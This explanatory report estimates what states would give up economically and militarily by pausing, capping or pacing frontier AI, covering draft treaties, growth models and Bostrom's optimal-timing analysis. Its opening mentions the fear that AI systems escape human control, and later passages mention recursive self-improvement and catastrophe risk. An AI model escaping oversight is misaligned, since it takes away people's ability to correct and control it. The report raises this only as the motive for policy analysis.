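# What states would give up by restraining frontier AI: economic and military estimates

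## What is given up under restraint and how it is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the work of building more capable ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Some researchers, and since September 2026 the heads of several of these companies, want it to go more slowly because they fear that AI systems will escape human control or help people build weapons and attack computer networks. One way to slow it is for states to agree on a pause (a temporary halt), a cap (a limit on capability or on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train a model) or pacing (a slower advance). In this report, "restraint" covers all three.

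States that accept restraint would give up some economic growth, and perhaps some military strength, that newer models would have brought them. How much they expect to lose affects whether they sign. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that models the choice as a race between two players. The result depends on the gap in capability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the winner's advantage exists at all. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. A very large winner's advantage does the most to shrink the range of cases in which an agreement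 is rational. Governments can only act on their own estimate of that advantage, so an inflated estimate could block a deal as surely as a correct one. US President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026) quotes in *AI slow down*, describes an advantage about as large as the model allows.

### Three proposals

The strictest terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would limit training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic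 operations a run takes. Runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither, which leaves some room for specialised models.

Developers have already trained models above that ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Signatories could keep running both, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. Better algorithms could still make models more capable under a fixed ceiling, so the draft also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence. Any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips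 are running old models or training new ones. The halt could last for decades.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a looser plan in July 2026. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the deal as a pause of "a couple of years" in frontier development. The two figures measure different things, since development can continue slowly before and after a pause, and the ten-year delay probably matters more for estimating what states would give up. In the discussion under the project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario contrasts Plan A, which slows progress in algorithms while companies keep building data centres in large numbers, with an alternative that would restrict the supply of compute. The hardware industry would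 presumably lose much less under Plan A than under MIRI's draft.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for even less restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan starts by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the last step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thinks would greatly reduce the danger, but the plan sets no duration. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would begin with narrow agreements with authoritarian governments, such as a ban on AI help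 with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November 2026, gives figures for part of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. In the sequel, Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

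An estimate of "the cost of slowing AI" could refer to a wait of weeks, a delay of ten years or a halt of several decades, and an estimate for one is close to useless for another.

### What a state would lose

The easiest loss to measure is output, meaning the goods and services the economy would have produced with newer models. Economists usually express it as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP).

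Asset values react sooner than GDP. A limit on frontier training could cut the share prices of AI companies, chipmakers and data-centre owners. But share prices reflect expected profits, which are mostly part of future output, so adding a stock-market fall to a GDP loss counts much of the same damage twice. Some of the fall may not be a national loss if the profits go to other domestic firms or customers get lower prices. Share prices can also rise. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait and of a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Investors may have liked the safety news or expected rivals to follow. One stock's movement on one morning, after news of such a short delay, does not show what a treaty would cost.

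Health is harder to include because GDP counts spending on medicine but not the extra years people live. An analyst who wants both in one total has to put a money value on a year of life. The total health gain can be large if AI improves medicine as much as its developers expect. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. That forecast may well be too optimistic, but if it is roughly right, even a two-year delay would cause deaths that later progress could not undo.

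It is safer to report lost military advantage separately from lost economic output. Military advantage is relative, so if two rivals stop at the same time, the gap between them stays about the same and each gives up only the lead it might have gained. One state's loss is also largely another's gain, which is not true of output. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", while Amodei wants American companies to slow down without losing that lead. An analyst who puts a monetary value on such a loss has to guess how likely a war or an act of coercion becomes and what it would cost.

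### The formula and the baseline

For everything that does have a money value, forgone value is the discounted sum of the yearly differences between two paths:

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t^{U}-Y_t^{R}}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $Y_t^{U}$ is output in year $t$ without restraint, $Y_t^{R}$ is output in the same year with it, $T$ is the last year counted, and $r$ is the discount rate, which gives later losses less weight. Both output paths are forecasts. The sum also assumes that the unrestrained path doesn't end in the disaster that advocates of restraint fear, so it is a gross cost. A state deciding whether to join has to weigh the harm it would avoid against $V$.

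Most published figures on AI and growth measure something else. They compare an economy that has AI with the same economy without any. No proposal above would create a world without AI: existing models stay in use, and firms, households and armies can go on learning to use them. Write $Y_t^{N}$ for output with no AI at all, and the published figure splits in two:

$$Y_t^{U}-Y_t^{N}=\left(Y_t^{U}-Y_t^{R}\right)+\left(Y_t^{R}-Y_t^{N}\right)$$

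Under restraint, states would give up only the gains that depend on the development an agreement prohibits. Existing AI, and whatever development the agreement still allows, would deliver the rest anyway. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to make the economy 10% larger in ten years, and wider adoption of today's models would account for six of those ten points. The loss from a ten-year freeze would then be four points in that year, and treating the whole forecast as the loss would overstate it by a factor of two and a half. The actual split is disputed. Semafor's columnist believes that current capabilities could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped at once, but he offers no estimate.

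Comparing the restrained path with the present causes the opposite error. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing Plan A, write that its slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". The phrase could mean that the economy doubles each year or that its growth rate does, and either would be far outside historical experience. Even with such a boom, governments could still have given up an enormous sum if output would have risen faster without the deal.

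The unrestrained path also has to include any slowing that would happen without a treaty. Anthropic has already put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, so it would give up nothing more under a treaty that required the same six-week delay.

### A two-year pause in numbers

In a simple example, an economy with an output of 100 grows 4% a year without restraint. During a two-year pause it grows 2% a year, because existing AI and other sources of growth still contribute. After two years its output is 104.0, against 108.2 without the pause, a shortfall of about 3.8%. Growth after the pause matters far more than the pause itself. In the table below, the middle path returns to 4% growth. On the last path, the delayed technology arrives quickly after the pause, and growth runs at about 6% for two years before settling at 4%.

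| Year | No restraint | Pause, then 4% growth | Pause, then quick catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 104.0 | 102.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 108.2 | 104.0 | 104.0 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 108.2 | 110.3 |
| 4 | 117.0 | 112.5 | 117.0 |
| 10 | 148.0 | 142.4 | 148.0 |

If growth simply returns to 4%, the 3.8% gap never closes. The economy reaches 108.2 a year late and stays a year behind. No invention is lost, but output in every later year is lower than it would have been, and in that sense the loss is permanent. With catch-up growth, the gap closes by year 4 and the loss is one of delay, but the economy has still produced about 8.3 less over the first three years, and that shortfall is never recovered.

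At a discount rate of 5%, a two-year pause costs 7.5% of one year's initial output in the catch-up case. In the persistent case, it costs about 34% over the first ten years and about 394% over all future years. That last figure is nearly four years of initial output and about fifty times the catch-up cost. If the discount rate is below the 4% growth rate, the total in the persistent case grows without limit as more years are counted, so the estimate depends entirely on how many years the analyst includes.

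How much of the postponed benefit is recovered after a pause depends on what happens during it. If companies keep building data centres and researchers keep learning, much of the benefit could arrive soon after the pause ends. If each advance depends on the one before it, and the agreement stops research as well as training, growth would more likely resume from where it stopped. On that reasoning, Plan A leaves more room for catch-up than MIRI's draft does, though neither has been tried.

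### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Many forecasts of AI's effect use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. When a firm adds workers and machines and its output rises in proportion, its TFP hasn't changed. When the same workers and machines produce more, because of better methods or better software, TFP has gone up. In growth rates,

$$g_Y=g_A+\alpha\,g_K+(1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

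where $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_A$ that of TFP, $g_K$ that of capital and $g_L$ that of labour. The weight $\alpha$ is capital's share of national income, for which economists often use a third. A 1% rise in TFP lifts output by 1% at once. It also makes new equipment more profitable, and in the standard growth model firms go on investing until output is about 1.5% higher. Two forecasters can therefore agree completely about AI and publish figures that differ by half, because one reports TFP and the other GDP.

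The loss from restraint also depends on whether the gain from AI comes once or keeps coming. If AI takes over a fixed set of office tasks, output rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate, which economists call a level effect. If AI speeds up research itself, so that productivity rises faster year after year, the result is a growth effect, which over time becomes much larger than a level effect. A restriction that permanently cut growth from 4% to 3.9% would take about forty years to open the 3.8% gap that the two-year pause opened in two, but the gap would keep widening, to about 9% after a century.

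The growth rate on the unrestrained path matters just as much. An economy running one year behind that path produces less by a fraction $g/(1+g)$ of unrestrained output, where $g$ is the annual growth rate. At 4% growth, the shortfall is 3.8%, as in the example. At 30%, a rate no large economy has sustained, it would be 23% in each year the lag lasted.

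## The case that restraint would forgo transformative growth

Rich economies now grow at about 2% a year. Some economists and AI executives expect growth of 10%, 18% or even 30% if AI could do almost all human work. At those rates, even a short pause would be a large loss. The forecasts rely on machines replacing both workers and researchers.

### Machines in place of workers

A country can build more machines but not more workers to run them, so each additional machine adds less output than the last. A builder with an excavator digs much faster than one with a shovel, but a second excavator adds almost nothing if there is only one driver. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In the standard growth model, with capital's share of income at a third, doubling the capital stock while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%. Ten times the capital gives a little more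 than twice the output, so each machine produces about a fifth as much as before but wears out just as fast. At some point all the economy's saving goes into replacing old equipment. From then on, output per worker rises only as fast as technology improves.

Suppose that AI, with robots for the physical work, could do everything workers do. Firms could then build labour the way they build machines, and doubling the capital stock would double output. Write $K$ for capital, $A$ for yearly output per unit of capital, $s$ for the share of output that people save and invest, and $d$ for the share of capital that wears out each year. The economy adds $sAK$ of new capital a year and loses $dK$, so capital and output both grow at the rate

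$$g=sA-d$$

Capital can pile up for ever without lowering this rate. How high it is depends mostly on $A$. Take a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05. Capital in a rich economy is worth roughly three years of output, which makes $A$ about one third:

$$0.2\times\tfrac{1}{3}-0.05\approx 1.7\%\qquad\qquad 0.2\times 1-0.05=15\%$$

An economy that replaced every worker with machines and changed nothing else would grow at about today's rate, though it could sustain that rate without new inventions. Growth of 15% would also require capital to become three times as productive. Capital productivity, $A$, equals 1 when the average piece of capital produces output equal to its own value in a year.

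Optimists expect this because AI labour is so cheap to reproduce. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a trained model onto new chips as soon as it has installed them. But $A$ is an average over the whole capital stock, including houses, roads and power stations, few of which will pay for themselves in a year. Chips also depreciate faster than buildings. If depreciation rose to 0.2, an $A$ of 1 would give no growth at all, and 15% growth would need an $A$ of 1.75. With the original depreciation and a higher saving rate of 0.4, an $A$ of 1 would give 35% growth. Nobody has observed an economy that runs on chips and robots, so these values are guesses.

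### Machines in place of researchers

The example above holds $A$ fixed. AI that does research could keep raising it. A common way to write this is

$$g_A=\frac{c\,R}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of productivity, $R$ is research effort, $c$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With human researchers, $R$ grows slowly, because it takes people to do the work. If AI does the research, better technology also means more and better researchers. Let $R$ grow in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{1-\beta}$.

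The outcome then depends on whether $\beta$ is above or below 1. Suppose the first doubling of productivity takes ten years. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the next doublings take about 7, 5 and 3.5 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit within about 34 years. Physical limits would stop this sooner, but growth could become very fast first. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the doublings take 10, 14 and 20 years, so growth slows even though machines do all the research.

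The idea has a historical precedent, since for much of history new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. Davidson (2021) added a loop in which ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson gave a probability above 30% that growth reaches 30% a year by 2100. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, deals with feedback loops in "innovation networks". AI research draws on more than one field. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers run more software experiments. A field with a high $\beta$ of its own might therefore still accelerate if other fields keep contributing to it.

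*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to future research to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration once the model includes economic feedback loops. The second channel therefore makes very fast growth possible in theory, but the evidence doesn't yet show how likely it is.

### Who forecasts double-digit growth

Amodei has put future growth at 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects 30% or more. Both base their figures mainly on what they think automated researchers and robots will be able to do. A few economists have reached similar figures with formal models. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of the growth that AI would add, and only two are in double digits.

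In the first of these, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that tasks differ in how much computation they need, and that AI takes over each task once it can handle that much. If AI can do every task within twenty years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%, because people then compete with machines that firms can build in any quantity. If full automation takes only five years, output grows about 19% a year, doubling every four years. The speed of automation therefore seems to affect when rapid growth starts more than how rapid it is. In their business-as-usual scenario, tasks have no upper limit of complexity, so AI never takes over all of them.

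The other is GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues (2025) built at Epoch AI, a research organisation. With its default settings, world output is growing 30% a year by 2035, and growth may already exceed 20% a year when 30% of tasks are automated. The model assumes a planner who invests whatever amount maximises people's welfare over time. For AI in 2025 alone, that amount is about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. No government or market has behaved like this planner. As Cunningham notes, Erdil doesn't expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years, and the team offers the model for qualitative insight, not exact prediction.

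The other twelve estimates are 2.8 percentage points or lower. Most assume that AI takes over only a limited share of tasks, and some economists also expect the work left to people to slow overall growth.

### Compounding, and what a pause would switch off

Restraint could forgo a large gain even without explosive growth, if AI would have raised the growth rate permanently. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), whose projection is also in Cunningham's list, start from productivity growth of 1.5% a year, which raises output by about a third over twenty years. They then suppose that AI makes the economy 18% more productive over ten years and, by speeding up innovation, permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth, so that output nearly doubles in twenty years. On those figures, the extra point of growth contributes more than the one-time 18% gain after about 17 years. After 50 years,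 the extra point alone makes the economy 63% larger than it would otherwise have been.

An agreement that removed only that one point of growth would have a barely noticeable effect in any single year, but most of the loss would fall on people alive decades later. This assumes that the point is lost permanently, and a temporary pause might only delay it.

With double-digit growth, the loss appears much sooner. The table below shows how far output would fall short by the end of a pause if output grew 2% a year during it.

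| Growth without restraint | Shortfall after 2 years | Shortfall after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 15% | 21% | 70% |
| 18% | 25% | 77% |
| 30% | 38% | 91% |

In the 15% row, frontier AI accounts for 13 of the 15 percentage points of growth, so restraint would prevent nearly nine tenths of it. Some opponents of a pause conclude that it would eventually halt progress in general. They compare it to stopping electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later ones would need it. Pause supporters often say that they favour technology and growth and make an exception only for AI, but these opponents argue that the exception would eventually cover almost everything.

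The arithmetic is right if the growth rates are right and existing AI adds nothing more to growth. But it assumes that the acceleration has already begun. On the same assumptions, a two-year pause that starts while growth is still 3% lowers output by about 2%, unless it also delays the acceleration by two years. The optimists mainly fear that delay, and the resulting loss depends on how soon they think the acceleration would have come.

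### Counting the lives lost to delay

None of these figures include health. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses years of life to measure what people would lose by delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. His calculation also includes the chance that AI kills everyone, which the growth forecasts leave out. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

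His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it still raises life expectancy when $(1-x)\times 1400>40$, which means $x$ below about 97%.

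A better model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom writes $m_0$ for the yearly death rate now (1/40), $m_1$ for the rate afterwards (1/1400), $p_0$ for the risk of catastrophe today and $r$ for the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the launch comes after $t$ years, expected remaining life is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

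The first term counts the years people live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Put differently, people should wait until the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$ and then launch. The last column of the table below gives that level, which follows from the formula; the waits are Bostrom's.

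| Yearly fall in risk | Wait at 5% initial risk | Wait at 20% | Wait at 50% | Wait at 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Waits are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon finished, and when it hardly improves, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. They are long only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

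The assumption of a constant death rate has a large effect on the result. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining life, but the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Far fewer people would therefore die in the early years of a delay than in the model. If the same formula uses 0.8%, the optimal wait for a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to roughly a decade, and the risk at which launching becomes optimal drops from 19% to about 6%.

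Other assumptions change the answer just as much. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the acceptable risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to 33%. At 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. Discounting future years at 3% raises the best wait to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero, and adding a typical degree of risk aversion raises it to 4.4 years.

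### When the model still favours a pause

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the time before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) from a pause after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause after AGI arrives is nine months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

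In the same scenario, if someone could also bring AGI forward, the best plan at 20% or 50% risk would be to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's draft treaty would do nearly the opposite by stopping training far below AGI. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to Bostrom's timing, although it would come before AGI as well as after.

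Bostrom thinks better medicine would justify a longer pause. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, a 50-year postponement might make sense, because most people alive now could expect to live to see the end of it.

He is more worried about how governments would carry out a pause. A national moratorium that exempted the military could move the work into secret weapons programmes. If a ban on new models let hardware and algorithms keep improving, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it was lifted. Under a tightly enforced global ban, no country could continue the work, so a temporary halt might become permanent. He sees some room for a deal if the US and China are level when dangerous systems are close. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. He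 writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections and replies

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Most of the detailed criticism concerns whose interests count. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and only the length and quality of their own lives. On the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor haste as well as delay, since people with elderly parents have a reason to hurry. He said he wouldn't defend the paper's stance as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so deserves separate study.

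Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the assumptions settle the answer in advance, because if only people now alive matter and only AI can save them, they should gamble on AI. He pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as evidence that governments do plan for people not yet born. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens and leave large debts to their successors. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it matters for predicting what governments will agree to, because hardly any would consider the end of their country no worse than the loss of its present citizens' remaining years.

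Another critic asked why Bostrom models safety progress in such detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Others proposed cryonics, which preserves the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would lengthen the best delay. But he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks there's a fair chance that current preservation methods already work. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, a pause should come as late as possible.

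Another complaint was that, under the simplest model, killing 97% of humanity would be acceptable if the rest could then live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied in the thread that a rise in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the first one omits. Several commenters brought up outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. The model leaves these out, and any serious chance of them would lengthen the wait.

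In the most informative reply, a commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. At 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the optimal delay grew from eight months to eleven years, about as long as the delay in Plan A, and expected remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Long delays reduce expected life so little in this model because the benefit is so large that its timing hardly matters, provided that people live to receive it.

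## The case that the forgone growth is modest

More than half of the low estimates in Cunningham's list come from one method. An economist estimates what share of tasks AI can do, what share of those firms would pay to automate, and how much automating each one would save, then multiplies the three figures. The results range from under 0.1 to about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Other economists expect AI to become far more capable than this method allows for, but still doubt that the whole economy would speed up to match.

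### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known calculation is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025). He relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share of GDP. For example, if tasks worth 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, the economy becomes 0.5% more productive.

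According to Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of US tasks, that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each automated task needs 27% less spending on labour. Multiplied together, these give 1.24%. But the saving applies only to wages, and tasks also use equipment and buildings. His published result of 0.71% implies that wages are about 57% of the cost:

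$$0.20\times0.23\times0.27\times0.57\approx0.71\%$$

That is the total rise in TFP over the ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while much of the remaining work depends on context and judgement. Allowing for that brings the ten-year gain below 0.53%.

All three inputs describe early systems. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who had people and GPT-4 judge which tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision (software that interprets images), but Acemoglu also applies it to language models. The 27% averages two experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. In one, professionals who used ChatGPT for writing took 40% less time, and in the other, an AI assistant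 made customer-support staff 14% more productive.

Better models could raise every one of these numbers. The table below shows how the result would change.

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Any one doubled | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| All three doubled | 5.7% | 0.55% |
| AI takes on every task, still saving 27% | 15% | 1.4% |

Even the last row is far from double-digit growth. But Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the formula is least reliable for the large changes that optimists care about.

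Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out every effect of AI except making existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy and then dismisses the most important channels in a sentence. The biggest omission is probably faster science, which a count of today's tasks would miss. This omission matters less for a ten-year forecast than for a fifty-year one.

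### The OECD and other estimates

Other economists have used the same formula with their own numbers. In Cunningham's list, Aghion and Bunel reread the evidence on each input and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. A study for the European Central Bank estimated about 0.3 points a year for the euro area. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which also uses the 23% from computer vision, projects that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. These percentages are increases in the level of output, not in its annual growth rate, and most of the increase comes in the first thirty years.

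Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, add links between industries. In their model, a productivity gain in one industry also helps the industries that buy from it, but growth is held back as industries that AI barely improves become a larger part of the economy. Assuming a 30% cost saving per task, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. The estimated TFP gain over ten years is between 2.5% and 6.2%, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's. The assumed savings are similar, so most of the gap probably comes from how many tasks AI reaches and how many firms use it. Fewer than 5% of US firms used AI in early 2024, so the modellers had little evidence on adoption.

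A 2025 OECD paper extended the method to the G7 countries. It estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the US and Britain, with gains up to 50% smaller in several other members.

### Why the slowest tasks hold back output

The multiplication counts each task's value separately, but most products need many tasks together. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and try to measure how much they matter.

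The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. As evidence for a low value, Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. Take a construction firm with two equally important tasks, designing houses and building them. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, its output is

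$$Y=\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{Y_1}+\dfrac{0.5}{Y_2}}$$

where $Y_1$ is the amount of design work and $Y_2$ the amount of building work, both starting at 1.

| Design work | Building work | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 |

If AI produces a hundred times as many designs, the firm's output doesn't quite double, and no number of designs could take it past 2. In the last row the designers have retrained as builders, which doubles the building work and nearly doubles output again. The firm can make that switch only once, and after that its output grows about as fast as its builders improve.

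The same reasoning applies to whole industries. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer if nothing else changed. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an op-ed in The Korea Times, says that manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the US and British economies, and that doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20%. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and workers staying in their jobs, the gain would be about 11%.

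Jones and Tonetti tested the idea on US data since 1950. At any given task, machines' productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving work to something that improves quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to decide which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

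In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. That happens only when machines take over the last weak links. The draft is preliminary, and an earlier version had output 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, puts growth in his fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040. Weak links alone therefore don't rule out double-digit growth within fifteen years.

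### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are much more optimistic about the technology than Acemoglu. Ben Moll is an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue. But they call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They note that Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They describe the uncertainty as enormous, say they aren't making a forecast, and leave open what happens by 2080 or 2100.

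People who expect modest growth suggest starting with how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling takes 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is today. Growth also has to climb from today's 2%, so the later years must be faster than the average. An economy that grows 2% a year for the first five years needs 6.1% a year for the next ten to double within the 15 years. The calculation shows how large an increase a double-digit forecast implies. The increase may sound absurd, though that doesn't rule it out.

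Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace workers. But they argue that in practice this would require five conditions to hold at the same time.

For the forgone growth to be large, AI would have to automate work quickly and across the whole economy. Past technologies took decades to raise productivity. In Cunningham's summaries, Aghion and Bunel say electricity took about 30 years, and economists at Goldman Sachs find that productivity booms usually begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted it. AI may spread faster because firms can get it over the internet. But a language model can't lay bricks or wash a patient, and manufacturers would have to build robots that could. Licensing and liability rules can also keep people in jobs that machines could do.

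For GDP growth to stay high, people would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. But automation makes goods cheaper, which can reduce their share of spending, and GDP statistics weight each good's growth by that share. Suppose half of all spending goes to automated goods whose output grows 30% a year, while output of everything else grows 1%. GDP grows by 15.5% at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the two, $\sigma$, is 0.5, the automated goods' share of spending falls to 22% after five years and 7% after ten. GDP growth drops to about 7% and then 3%, although output of the automated goods is still growing 30% a year.

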